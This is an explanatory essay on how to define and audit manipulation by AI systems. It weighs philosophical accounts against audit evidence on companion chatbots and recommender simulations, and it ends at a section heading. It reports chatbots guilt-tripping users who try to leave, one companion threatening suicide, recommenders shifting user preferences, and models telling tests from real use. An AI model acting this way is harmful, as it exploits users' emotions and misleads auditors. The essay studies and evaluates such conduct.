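# Intent-based and effect-based tests for manipulation by AI systems

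## What does it mean to say that an AI system manipulates someone?

In the everyday sense, manipulating people means steering what they think, feel or do by some means other than honest argument or outright force. Guilt trips, nagging and gaslighting (making people doubt their own judgment) are familiar examples that most of us recognise without a definition. Philosophers have been trying to define manipulation since the late 1970s, nearly always with a human manipulator in mind. Companies now offer conversational software to hundreds of millions of people, so the lack of an agreed definition has become a practical problem. Users, researchers and regulators want to know whether a particular system manipulates, and they cannot simply judge its character as they would a person's.

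Some worries about AI manipulation concern people who use AI as a tool, for instance to write disinformation. The manipulator is then a human, and the old questions about motive apply. Systems that influence their users in ways their makers never planned are harder to judge. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a recommender system whose training rewards it for keeping people watching. Even if nobody at the company thought of the tactic, the system might learn to steer people into a long video series, which they then finish because they have already spent hours watching it.

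### Persuasion, coercion, deception and nudging

Rational persuasion gives people reasons and leaves the judgment to them, as when a doctor explains what an operation would do and why she recommends it. Coercion works by leaving only one acceptable option. When a robber demands a wallet at gunpoint, the victim hands it over with their reasoning intact.

To deceive someone is to try to make them believe something you think is false, as when a seller winds back a car's mileage counter. Carroll and colleagues count deception as only one kind of manipulation, because people can also manipulate others by telling them only true things. For example, someone who wants to keep you off a plane can tell you about recent crashes.

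Nudging arranges a choice so that people are more likely to pick one option while the others stay open. A cafeteria manager who puts the fruit at eye level is nudging. Whether nudges are manipulative is disputed. Their defenders point out that something has to go at eye level, so the manager may as well choose well. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, replies with an analogy. Passengers in a crowded subway car cannot help bumping into one another, but this does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival job candidate out through the closing doors.

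The boundaries of manipulation are unclear in other cases too. Graphic pictures of diseased lungs may put people off smoking without telling them anything new, but few would call the pictures manipulative. Carroll and colleagues distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion by its *covertness*, the degree to which a person is unaware of being influenced or of how or why. They class influence that people know about as persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they don't. Covertness seems promising as a criterion, but guilt trips and nagging commonly count as manipulation even though, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, they are hard to miss. Classing an unwelcome guilt trip as coercion also seems wrong, since its target can still walk away.

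### Aim, process and effect

Proposed definitions of manipulation use different criteria. Under an *intent-based criterion*, an influence is manipulation only if the influencer has a certain aim or attitude, such as wanting to lead someone astray. A *process-based criterion* concerns how the influence works on the person's reasoning, for instance by bypassing or corrupting it, though philosophers disagree about what counts as either. An *effect-based criterion* concerns how the influence affects, or is likely to affect, the person's beliefs, choices or interests.

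Many definitions combine process and aim. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of an interface that warns chatbot users about manipulation, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user toward an objective that the user cannot see. Covert steering describes a process, but the definition also involves aim because it presupposes an objective.

Carroll and colleagues distinguish four ingredients of manipulation: intent, covertness, harm and incentive. The first three correspond roughly to aim, process and effect. An *incentive* is a feature of training or deployment that rewards a system for producing a certain effect. A system can have an incentive and never act on it, perhaps because its training was too short or it had too little data. It can also behave manipulatively by accident, without any incentive. An incentive may therefore be a good reason to suspect an aim,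 but it is not itself an aim.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats what manipulation is and when it is wrong as separate questions. Suppose an interrogator plays on a captured terrorist's feelings until she reveals where she has hidden a bomb. It is natural to say that he manipulates her and that he is right to do it. If manipulation meant wrongful influence, this would be a contradiction, and anyone investigating a chatbot would have to decide whether its influence was wrong before reporting that it had manipulated someone. Few philosophers favour such a definition. However, effect-based criteria that refer to harm still involve part of the moral question, because calling an outcome harmful is a value judgement.

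### Definition and evidence

What makes something manipulation is different from the evidence people use to detect it. The law, for example, defines murder partly by the killer's state of mind, typically an intention to kill or to cause serious injury. Jurors can't observe that intention, so prosecutors prove it from outward facts, such as that the defendant bought the poison a week earlier, insured the victim's life and lied to the police. Intent is still part of the definition, even though all the evidence for it is external.

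Evidence of intent can matter even when a definition does not require intent. Carroll and colleagues report that most American law on deceptive trade practices does not require intent, but that courts still treat proof of it as key evidence.

The fact that nobody can observe an AI system's intentions directly is not enough reason to reject an intent-based criterion. Jurors in a murder trial cannot observe intentions either, but they can infer them from evidence such as a purchase of poison, because they know a great deal about people and why people buy poison. The comparison is weaker for a language model because nobody has that kind of background knowledge about it. The model learned from human writing and can produce a pleading sentence whether or not it has anything like the intention a person would have in pleading. The strength of the comparison also depends partly on what it would mean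 for an AI system to intend an effect, and researchers have proposed formal definitions of this that do not assume consciousness.

### A chatbot that does not want the user to leave

Consider a companion chatbot, an app that people use for friendship or romance. A user types "I have to go". The chatbot answers, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" The user feels guilty and stays another twenty minutes.

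The wording of the reply comes from a real chatbot answer recorded in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), which audited six popular companion apps. For each app, the researchers ran 200 short conversations in which a language model played the user, then sent a goodbye from a prepared list and recorded the answer. On five of the apps, 37.4% of the answers used at least one tactic that the researchers classed as emotional manipulation, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. About a fifth of the manipulative answers implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot. Others hinted at something the user would miss ("By the way I took a selfie today") or ignored the goodbye.

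Scripted farewells show how the apps respond when someone tests them. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Hiniker, 2026) adds evidence from ordinary use, drawn from diaries and interviews with 16 young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions. Their companions coaxed them to keep talking and claimed to need their care, and one threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but the pleading clearly also occurs outside the audit.

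The guilt in the example is partly an assumption. In an experiment with 1,161 participants, De Freitas and colleagues had a chatbot send either a plain goodbye or one of five manipulative messages after a 15-minute chat. People who got the "I exist solely for you" message stayed about 42 seconds on average, compared with 16 seconds for those who got the plain goodbye, and sent about four times as many messages. Guilt did not explain the difference. The researchers had partly expected this, since a single short conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot gives people little to feel guilty about. Among those who wrote back after the pleading message, more than half were being polite. A user who has been attached to a chatbot for months might well react differently, and the example assumes that its user does.

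Why did the chatbot produce that message? At least four explanations fit the same text.

1. The operator ordered it. The company that runs the app wrote instructions telling the model to discourage users from leaving, or gave it a clingy character to play.
2. Training rewarded longer sessions. Replies that kept people typing scored better, and the model came to produce more of them, without anyone having thought of guilt.
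3. The model imitated human dialogue. Novels and scripts are full of lovers who beg each other to stay, and a model trained on such text may continue a farewell scene the way the scenes usually go.
4. The model planned it. Something in the computation behind the reply represented the user staying as a result, and the model chose the words because they would bring that result about.

The explanations can also combine. A model may pick up the pleading line from fiction, and a reward for long sessions may then make it more frequent. Companies also have a commercial motive. De Freitas remarked in the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) that an app that earns from engagement can detect from a goodbye exactly when it is about to lose the user. But this motive does not show how the message arose, and De Freitas and colleagues leave the cause open, naming optimisation,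 developers' prompts and fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) as candidates. Their sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, gave no manipulative answers, which they take as a sign that design intent matters. They may be right, but Flourish is only one app, and it could differ from the others in its instructions, training and underlying model all at once.

On an intent-based criterion, whether the chatbot manipulates the user depends on whether the operator, the developer or the model itself selected the message because it would keep the user in the conversation. It also depends on whose aim counts. An operator who orders guilt trips has an aim even if the model has none, and it is not obvious whether that makes the chatbot a manipulator or only an instrument.

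The process-based questions concern what happened between the user reading the message and deciding to stay. Was guilt a fitting response to a program that claimed to need the user? If not, the guilt was a *faulty mental state*, meaning a belief, emotion, desire or pattern of attention that fails to meet the standard for that kind of state. Did the user see the plea as a way of keeping people on the app, and would seeing it that way have stopped it from influencing them?

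Applying an effect-based criterion requires a *baseline*, the state of affairs without the influence. If a user tries to leave a conversation and the AI system's reply keeps them there, the baseline is how long they would have stayed after a plain goodbye. The criterion must also specify whether a changed choice is enough or whether the user must end up worse off, since a user who stayed an extra twenty minutes may have lost sleep or found comfort on a bad evening.

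### What an outside auditor can see

The company behind the app could answer some of these questions from its own records, but it has reasons not to look or not to disclose what it finds. An *outside auditor* is a person or body that assesses an AI system without having built or operated it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "auditing" more narrowly, for rigorous third-party checks with deep and secure access to non-public information. Under the wider definition used here, academics who type farewells into a publicly available app are also outside auditors.

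Auditors' access to AI systems varies widely, and the usual terms for it are unreliable. Writers mostly agree that "black-box" access means the auditor sends inputs and reads outputs, but they use "grey-box" in different ways. For Brundage and colleagues, it can include the model's intermediate reasoning. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses it for logs, operators' instructions and other records of deployment, while *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses it for limited access to a model's internals. An auditor with grey-box access may or may not have read the operator's instructions, which makes a large difference in the farewell case, so it is safer to describe plainly what the auditor can see.

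| Grade of access | What the auditor has | In the farewell case |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | The ability to send inputs and read replies | The pleading message, and replies to any other farewells the auditor types |
| Outputs plus studies of users | Measurements on people who talk to the system | How long people stay after the plea and after a plain goodbye, and what they report feeling |
| Instructions and training records | The operator's instructions, the training data and the rewards | Any order to hold on to users, and whether longer sessions raised the model's score |
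| Reasoning text and internals | The intermediate text a model generates before its answer, and the activity inside the network | What the model generated and computed just before the plea |

Real access rarely matches one row exactly. An auditor might hold training records but never have studied a user, or see the instructions but not the rewards. Still, the grade of access limits what anyone can conclude. Dehghantanha and Homayoun give an invented example in which an AI assistant at a financial firm starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product. The firm can check its logs and instructions, and the model's developer can test whether someone poisoned the training data. A regulator who sees only the harmful outputs has to reconstruct the cause by probing the system's behaviour or a stand-in model, and reaches a much less certain conclusion.

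Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that third-party evaluators typically had *output-only access*, with no view of training, internals or hidden reasoning. Auditors can generate new conversations at will, but the ones that matter most take place between a single user and the platform. Belli (2026) observes in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* that an outsider may have to ask users to donate them. The conversations auditors generate may also be unrepresentative, because models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second *International AI Safety Report*. A chatbot that lets every scripted user leave without protest might still plead with a lonely customer to stay.

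## Can manipulation be defined by how it works on a person's reasoning?

An auditor can examine how a chatbot's message works on the reader even if they cannot find out why the chatbot sent it. A process-based criterion for manipulation would therefore be convenient, but philosophers have proposed several and not agreed on one. Most start by contrasting manipulation with rational persuasion, which simply gives people good reasons and lets them decide.

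### Bypassing and subverting reason

In 1974 the philosopher Lawrence Stern described manipulation as "subverting or by-passing another person's rational or moral capacities" to get some result. This seems to be the most popular account of what sets manipulation apart, according to Cohen (2025) in *An Elusive Concept*. Influence that bypasses reason does not engage it at all, while influence that subverts reason engages it but makes it work badly. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, describes the capacities involved as those that let people revise their beliefs logically, weigh options against their own values, adjust to new information, and act on their judgment about what they have most reason to do.

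Strictly, bypassing means that these capacities play no part. The usual example is subliminal advertising as popularly imagined, where a message too brief to notice makes you want a Coke. Hardly any everyday manipulation works this way. A father who says "after all I've done for you" relies on his daughter to understand him, remember what he did and conclude that she owes him something. A child who nags for sweets needs the parent to understand what would stop the nagging. Gorin's own example is a politician who privately doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture at rallies. The tactic works only if religious voters infer from the quotations that he shares their faith.

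If any influence other than giving reasons counted as bypassing, the definition would cover guilt trips and nagging, but also a great deal else. It would include graphic smoking warnings and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, dressing up for an interview. One smart outfit is poor evidence of what a candidate is like from day to day, yet few of us would accuse the candidate of manipulating the panel. Cohen adds smiling at a clerk and patting a discouraged colleague on the shoulder. Even tone of voice would count, since "Go on, do as you said!" can be an order, a plea or a taunt depending on the tone, which is not an argument. In another chapter of the same book, *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor* (2025), Cohen argues that rational persuasion and other kinds of influence are often two aspects of the same thing.

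A natural way to fix the definition is to count some emotional appeals as rational, since fear is a reasonable response to lung cancer. But then we need a way to separate reasonable emotional appeals from manipulative ones, which is more or less what we wanted the definition for.

Defining manipulation as subverting reason is more promising, and Gorin tries several ways to make the idea precise. In the simplest version, a manipulator creates a state of mind that stops the person from reasoning properly. For example, officials who want to pass a bill might frighten the public about security before introducing it. But some manipulators only exploit a bias that people already have. Gorin imagines a doctor who thinks an expensive treatment would be wasted on a 90-year-old patient who has at most six months to live and wants every treatment she can get. Instead of telling her that 90% of patients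 survive the treatment, the doctor tells her, also truthfully, that 10% do not, and she declines it.

To cover this case, one could say that an influence subverts people's reasoning if it stops them from pursuing their own ends effectively. The patient wanted the best chance of a longer life, and the doctor's wording led her to choose an option that made it less likely. Gorin replies with a case involving two cousins, Jacques and James. Jacques believes that without God, life would be meaningless and he would have no reason to live. James, who stands to inherit his money, presents him with the best arguments against God's existence. Jacques thinks them over, accepts them and kills himself. James has surely manipulated Jacques, even though Jacques reasoned well from his own beliefs.

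Perhaps Jacques was still wrong, because a godless life can be worth living. We might then say that good reasoning responds to the reasons there really are, whether or not the person already accepts them. Gorin has a counterexample to this too. Someone plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months. To win your trust, they spend those months giving you sensible advice and sound arguments, but they have to leave the country before they can tell the lie. You were right to take the advice, but if you later found the plan in their diary, you would probably say they had been manipulating you all along.

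The manipulative part of this last story seems to be the plan, which is a matter of intent. A defender of process-based criteria could insist that the manipulation would have started only with the lie. That view is defensible but awkward for an auditor, because a chatbot that built up trust in order to exploit it later would pass every process-based check until it did so.

### Hidden influence

On another version of the bypassing idea, manipulation escapes a person's conscious attention. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people are not consciously aware of and could not easily become aware of. Alan Strudler (2005) had made a similar point in causal terms, saying that the influence has the desired effect only because the person is unaware of how that effect comes about. This suggests testing for manipulation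 by telling people what is going on and seeing whether the influence still works.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry grants that covertness fits framing effects, misdirection and gaslighting, but open pressure remains a difficulty. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing, and neither do adolescents who urge a friend to smoke. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, add that people complain about manipulative advertising while they are looking at it, for example when ads for camping gear keep appearing after they have watched one outdoor documentary. If manipulation were hidden by definition, these people would be misusing the word.

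Some philosophers reply that the manipulator's intent is hidden even when the influence is not. Radim Belohrad, in *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation* (2019), holds that manipulation essentially involves deception about the manipulator's intentions. Gregory Whitfield (2020) requires only that the manipulator use methods that obscure the intention and make it deniable. Both accounts fit Shakespeare's Iago, who destroys Othello while posing as his friend, and some guilt trips ("I'm not trying to make you feel bad, I'm just saying I'll be alone at Christmas"). But they don't fit the teenager, whose aim is obvious and who would see no point in denying it.

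Jongepier and Klenk consider another way to defend the hidden-influence view, by distinguishing kinds of awareness. You might know in a general way that Facebook is manipulating you but forget it while you are scrolling. This distinction seems useful for companion chatbots, since users can know that they are talking to a commercial product and still forget it when the conversation becomes intimate. It does not help with the teenager, however, whose parents are aware of the nagging in every sense. Covertness therefore seems to be common in manipulation but not necessary for it.

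### Faulty mental states

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) defines manipulating people as trying to get them into a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, an emotion that does not suit the situation, or attention fixed on something that matters little to the choice. Deception is the special case in which the faulty state is a belief. This definition does not require manipulation to be hidden, and it does not set reason against emotion.

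This account handles emotional appeals better than the bypassing account does. Pictures of diseased lungs make smokers afraid of something that really is dangerous, whereas Iago makes Othello jealous even though his wife has done nothing wrong. Noggle asks whether the influencer is trying to improve or degrade the other person's position for making a decision. Cohen rejects the account but still calls it perhaps the most compelling in the literature.

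Its defenders disagree about whose standards count. In Noggle's original version, the standards are the influencer's own. Suppose a woman sincerely believes that bread is poisonous and frightens her brother into giving it up. She thinks his fear is fitting, so she is not manipulating him. Others say that the mental state an influencer causes must actually be faulty, and on that version she is manipulating him. The choice matters for AI systems. Scientists can establish whether bread is poisonous, but it is far from clear what it would mean for a chatbot to regard a user's fear as fitting, or how anyone would find out. The factual version is also closer to a pure process-based criterion, because it does not depend on the influencer's view.

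Gorin objects that people sometimes manipulate others into doing what the manipulators sincerely think is best. A doctor might use a framing effect to help a severely depressed patient make a choice the patient would endorse when well. Noggle could reply that the means are faulty even if the choice is good, because the patient is responding to the wording rather than the odds. Belohrad argues that Noggle's account can withstand Gorin's criticism.

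Pressure is a more serious problem for the account. Suppose a friend makes it clear that he will sulk for a week if you don't come to his party. You correctly believe that he will, and you reasonably dread it, so you go. He has emotionally blackmailed you, but you don't seem to have been in any faulty mental state.

### Pressure and weakness of will

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King (1986) give the example of a doctor who lets a patient know that he will be upset if she refuses a drug. She is not convinced that she needs it, but she takes it to stay on good terms with him. Refusing would have been awkward but not overwhelmingly difficult. On the pressure account, manipulation falls between persuasion and coercion, as it does in this case. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver (1992) draw the line between manipulation and coercion at incentives so strong that we could not reasonably expect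 any rational person to resist them.

The pressure account covers nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail, but it leaves out misdirection, which need not involve pressure. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes, most supporters of the account claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation. They could then define manipulation as trickery or pressure. That definition fits the examples, but it does not explain why we use one word for two such different things.

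Noggle argues in *Manipulation* (2025) that trickery and pressure both work by inducing a mistake. In trickery the mistake is a faulty mental state, while in pressure it is weakness of will, or *akrasia*, which means acting against your own judgment about what is best to do. The nagged parent, for example, buys the phone while still thinking it is a bad idea.

Pressure probably does not always work like this. Another parent might calmly decide that a quiet month is worth the price of a phone. That could be a sensible trade given the nagging, yet it still seems natural to say that the teenager has manipulated them. Similarly, the patient might be right to value a good relationship with her doctor above avoiding an unnecessary pill. Noggle could deny that these cases are manipulation or look for a subtler mistake, but either reply makes the account less intuitive. The debate is far from settled,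 and in *Manipulation: A Debate*, De Marco and Davies announced an exchange between Noggle and Cohen for the September 2026 issue of the *Journal of Practical Ethics*, with commentaries by four other authors to follow in March 2027.

### Reading the guilt message from a transcript

Suppose an auditor has only the transcript of the companion chatbot's farewell, which includes the user's "I have to go", the chatbot's plea, and the twenty minutes of conversation that followed. How much of each account can the auditor apply?

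| Account | What the transcript shows | What else the auditor needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing, strictly understood | The user read the message and answered it, which is enough to rule out bypassing | Nothing |
| Bypassing, loosely understood | The reply appeals to the user's feelings | Whether such an appeal is out of place here |
| Subverting reason | What the chatbot said, and any values or plans the user mentioned | The user's other beliefs and values, and whether the reply distorted their reasoning |
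| Hidden influence | Anything the chatbot disclosed about why it wants the user to stay | What the user knew, and what they noticed at the time |
| Faulty mental state | The claims the chatbot made about itself | Whether the claims are true, and what the user believed and felt |
| Pressure | The plea, and how often the chatbot repeated it | How hard this user found it to refuse |
| Inducing a mistake | That the user announced a plan to leave and then stayed | Whether the user still thought it best to leave |

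Strict bypassing is the only account that can be applied using the transcript alone, but almost no message that people read and respond to would count as manipulation under it. The loose version counts the guilt message as manipulation, but it also counts "I loved talking to you, sleep well!"

Under the faulty-mental-state account, whether a message is manipulative depends a good deal on facts that an auditor can investigate. A companion app serves many customers, so "I exist solely for you" is false if the user takes it literally. If the program does not need anyone, guilt about abandoning it is unfitting. But some users ask a chatbot to play a possessive lover, and they may enjoy the pleading without believing it. The transcript may not include that request if the user made it weeks earlier.

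The user may also have replied out of politeness rather than guilt, as many participants did in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues. Being polite to software might be a mistake if the user thinks the chatbot would otherwise be hurt. But plenty of people say "please" and "thank you" to chatbots out of habit, knowing that they are talking to software, and it would be odd to call their courtesy a faulty mental state.

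The chatbot openly asks the user to stay, but other parts of the influence may be hidden. The user might not know that the company earns more from longer sessions, if it does, or that the app sends similar pleas to other people. Someone who has read about companion apps may see through the message at once, while a lonely 15-year-old may not. The pressure also varies between users, and a transcript of one conversation may not show how long the user and the chatbot have been talking.

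The mistake account is easier to apply to this transcript than to most, because the user stated a plan just before the chatbot tried to change it. But "I have to go" is weak evidence of a considered judgment, since people also say it when they are a little bored. The user may have changed their mind for a good reason, or stayed while still thinking they should be asleep. An auditor who could contact users might ask them the next morning whether they wished they had left.

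### A concept without a sharp boundary

Every account so far has faced plausible counterexamples. One response is to keep looking for a better definition. Another is to conclude that manipulation has no such definition, a view that Felicia Ackerman defended in 1995 and Cohen has since developed in *Manipulation: The Anatomy* (2025). Cohen treats manipulation as a *cluster concept*, with a set of criteria none of which is necessary. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains, the unifying idea is the metaphor of operating a person like a machine. How well the metaphor fits depends on features such as whether the influence exploits a psychological vulnerability, how transparent it is, whether its effects are unwelcome, and how far it departs from what people expect in the situation. Intention is only one of these features. Influences range from clear cases of manipulation to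 clear cases of something else, with no line in between.

Cohen also thinks that applying the concept takes social understanding that no definition can supply. In *An Elusive Concept*, he describes David, who hopes Dina will bring her friend to a party because he is attracted to the friend. In one version, Dina asks David whether she should go, and he truthfully tells her that she would meet useful people there. In the other, David knows that Dina is attracted to him, and he approaches her with the same advice unprompted. Cohen considers only the second version manipulative, although David's advice and ulterior motive are the same in both. If Cohen is right, an auditor who sees only the advice cannot tell whether it is manipulative. Even an auditor who also knows the motive may need to know who started the conversation and how the people in it felt about each other.

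A concept can be useful without a precise boundary. Jongepier and Klenk borrow a comparison with mountains, which geologists study even though nobody can say exactly what makes something a mountain. But a pass-or-fail audit needs a precise boundary. Clear cases would cause little trouble: a companion that threatens suicide because its user wants to break up, as one did in Hiniker's interviews, should fail on any sensible weighting of the features. The guilt message is harder. One auditor might give most weight to the user's stated wish to leave, and another to the plea being made openly. They could agree on all the facts and reach different verdicts without either making an error.

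An audit can deal with this by setting a threshold. A threshold is acceptable if everyone understands it as a convention, like a speed limit, and whoever sets it considers the consequences of false alarms and missed cases. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2025) similarly thinks an approximate definition is enough for legislation.

Alternatively, the auditor could report each feature separately, without an overall verdict. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024) is sceptical of such lists. Long lists are hard to turn into design requirements, and the requirements can conflict, for example when more transparency makes it harder to prevent harm. A list also doesn't explain why the same ban or penalty should apply to two influences that have no features in common.

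These are good objections to basing a single prohibition on a list. They are weaker against a report that names particular features. The philosopher Anne Barnhill (2022) recommends a similar approach for applied ethics, which is to identify what about an influence prompts the complaint and ask whether that sort of influence is a problem. An auditor could tell a company that its app begs users to stay after they have said they want to leave, and the company could stop this, without either deciding whether the begging is manipulation.

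## Can manipulation be defined by its outcome for the person?

If a company learns that its chatbot begs users to stay, it might argue that nobody is worse off for it. An auditor could try to check this, and under an effect-based criterion the answer would largely settle whether the begging is manipulation. Such a criterion appeals for AI systems in large part because the auditor would not need to know why the chatbot begs. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that definitions that refer to intentions run into trouble when the system itself may be the manipulator, since most people assume that AI systems have no intentions.

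The simplest effect-based definition, that manipulation is any influence that leaves a person worse off, is too broad. It would include a stranger who unknowingly gives you the wrong directions. More careful definitions either add a condition about the person's reasoning or replace welfare with another standard, such as what the person would choose if better informed.

### Three definitions

In *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, Barnhill builds on Noggle's idea that manipulating people means getting them into a faulty mental state, and adds a condition about self-interest. Her 2014 wording, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires that the person go wrong in a way that typically works against their own interests, or probably does so in the present context.

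The earlier draft reaches this clause through a series of invented cases. In one, Karl Rove tells President Bush that tough-looking decisions will get him re-elected, so Bush goes to war. Bush's motives are far too selfish, and Rove knows it, but Barnhill does not think Rove has manipulated him, because Rove has only given him advice that serves Bush's interests.

For Barnhill, manipulation doesn't have to be bad for the person. She considers it manipulation when a nurse gets a stubborn heart patient to take medicine that is good for him by asking flirtatiously, "You're not going to make me beg, are you?" The word "typically" in her definition covers this case, since choosing treatments because of a flirtation is a bad habit even if it works out well this time. The part about context covers the reverse case. Suppose Rove is secretly working for Bush's opponent and stirs up a competitive streak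 that usually serves Bush well, because he knows it will put voters off during a debate.

The draft also required the influence to be intentional, but the published definition does not, so someone could apply it to a chatbot without determining what the chatbot intends. The person must still end up in a faulty mental state, so the definition isn't purely effect-based.

Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, proposed a definition specifically for AI systems that act by producing text. On their account a system's message is manipulative if it meets all of these conditions:

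1. The person registers something from the system.
2. The person responds in a way that benefits the system.
3. The response has at least one of three causes: the message bypassed the person's rational deliberation, the person adopted a faulty mental state, or the person was under pressure because the system would impose a cost for not doing what it said.

The list of causes combines the main process-based accounts. The requirement that the system benefit is more unusual, and Kenton and colleagues include it to separate manipulation from error. A system "benefits" if the person's response improves its score on the objective its developers trained it for, or on an objective that researchers infer from its behaviour in unfamiliar situations. The definition does not require intent. It also does not require harm to the person, because Kenton and colleagues would rather know about every such influence,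 including the helpful ones. They accept that this makes the definition broad, so it could include a joke that briefly makes someone believe something false, or a story with a plot twist.

Suppose the companion chatbot's plea makes a user feel unwarranted guilt and stay for another twenty minutes. Under this definition, the plea is manipulative if training rewarded long sessions, but probably just an error if training took no account of session length. "Benefit" must be read loosely here, to mean that training rewarded this kind of response, because a finished model gains nothing when a user stays unless the company keeps training it on its conversations. Developers can often check what training rewarded, but an auditor who sees only the system's outputs cannot.

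*Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney, 2024) defines a statement as manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move people's behaviour further from what they would endorse under "semi-ideal conditions". The definition doesn't depend on whether the system benefits or on the process in the person's mind. People are in semi-ideal conditions when they have seen all the publicly available information that bears on the choice and have had enough time to think about it. They don't have to reason well or draw the right conclusions. Tarsney keeps the conditions modest so that researchers could put people in them, or close to them, and find out what they endorse.

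The standard is what a better-informed version of the person would endorse for her actual, less informed self. For example, someone who has read everything about a medicine has no reason to look it up, but she might well advise her uninformed self to do so.

A parallel definition of deception shows how the measurement is supposed to work. Say a woman thinks there is a 30% chance that a supplement works, and under semi-ideal conditions she would put it at 60%. A statement that lowers her estimate counts as deceptive. So does one that raises it to 95%, because it moves her from 30 points away from 60% to 35 points away. A sales pitch that raises it to 80% exaggerates but doesn't count as deceptive, because it leaves her only 20 points away.

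Tarsney argues that it would invite paternalism to judge a system by whether people end up believing what the evidence supports and doing what is good for them. A system that met this standard might hide evidence about the side effects of vaccines to keep people's overall confidence in vaccines at the right level. Whoever built or regulated the system would also be deciding what is good for everyone else.

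### Compared with what?

All effect-based criteria need a baseline, and the choice of baseline can reverse the verdict. Suppose a woman sees friends three evenings a week when she installs a companion app, and only once a week a year later. Whether the app has left her worse off depends on what her current situation is compared with.

A woman might use an app that pleads with her to stay whenever she wants to leave, and now see friends one evening a week instead of three. Compared with her earlier state, she has lost two evenings. But perhaps two of her friends moved away and another had twins, and without the app she would have become withdrawn and stopped going out altogether. Compared with that outcome, she has gained an evening. With a similar app that says a plain goodbye, she would have seen friends twice a week, so she has lost an evening because of the pleading. All three comparisons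 can be correct because each uses a different baseline.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) showed the same thing numerically in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They simulated users whose tastes changed depending on what a recommender system showed them, and scored each system by how well the items users picked matched their preferences. They measured this match against the preferences users had at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed "naturally". Ideally, "naturally" would mean how people's tastes would change if they could see and take in all the available content. Since nobody can do that, the researchers approximated it with a recommender that picked items at random.

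| Preferences used for scoring | Recommender trained for immediate engagement | Recommender trained for long-term engagement | Long-term recommender trained on all three scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those users had at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those users started with | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those users would have developed "naturally" | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The recommender trained only for long-term engagement scored best when judged by the preferences users had at the time, and worst on both other measures. It had shifted users towards tastes that were easier to satisfy, then satisfied them. The researchers designed the simulation to let a recommender benefit from doing this, so the results don't indicate how much real recommenders change people. But they show that an auditor who measures satisfaction at the end could give the highest rating to the system that changed its users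 most.

The "natural" baseline may not exist, because a person's preferences may never develop without influence. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, simulated people who become more interested in whatever they see, and even a completely random recommender caused some drift in their preferences. Similarly, a real person without a companion app still has a phone, a television and a family, all of which affect what they want.

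Farquhar and colleagues wanted to train systems that have no incentive to change people's preferences, which also required a baseline. They describe three options: simulate what would happen under a trusted policy, use a rule of thumb for how preferences usually change, or freeze preferences where they started. In their recommender simulation, all three reduced preference drift by similar amounts, with the trusted policy slightly ahead. So the choice of baseline does not always matter much, but it's hard to know this without trying more than one.

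### Harm to particular people

The idea of harm needs a baseline too. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from the most widely accepted philosophical account, on which an action harms people if they would have been better off without it. They turn this into a formula that compares what happened with what would have happened under a chosen default action:

harm = expected value of max(0, *U*(default) − *U*(actual))

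Here *U* is the person's utility, a number for how good an outcome is by that person's preferences. If the person would have been better off under the default, the harm is the difference in utility. If not, the harm is zero, and a matching formula gives the benefit. The formula uses an expected value because nobody knows what would have happened.

Their main example involves a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. A second treatment cures 80% and kills the other 20%. The two are equally good if judged only by survival, but half of the patients killed by the second treatment would have lived without it. These patients make up 10% of the total, so the second treatment has an expected harm of 0.1, while the first has an expected harm of zero.

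This makes manipulation hard to measure by experiment. In the farewell experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people stayed an average of about 26 seconds longer after the pleading message than after a plain goodbye. Everybody may have lingered a little, or most people may have left as usual while a few stayed far longer, which would be much more worrying. No participant received both messages at the same moment, so we cannot tell from the averages who would have left sooner after a plain goodbye. Richens and colleagues explain that working out harm to individuals requires a causal model of the situation as well as data on outcomes, although researchers can still put an upper limit on the harm without a full model.

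Someone also has to choose the default action. Richens and colleagues suggest a placebo for measuring the harm of a medicine, and standard clinical practice for measuring the harm of a negligent decision. Similarly, a plain goodbye is a sensible default for judging the plea. A better default for judging the whole product might be what users would do with their evenings if the app did not exist.

### Failed attempts and honest mistakes

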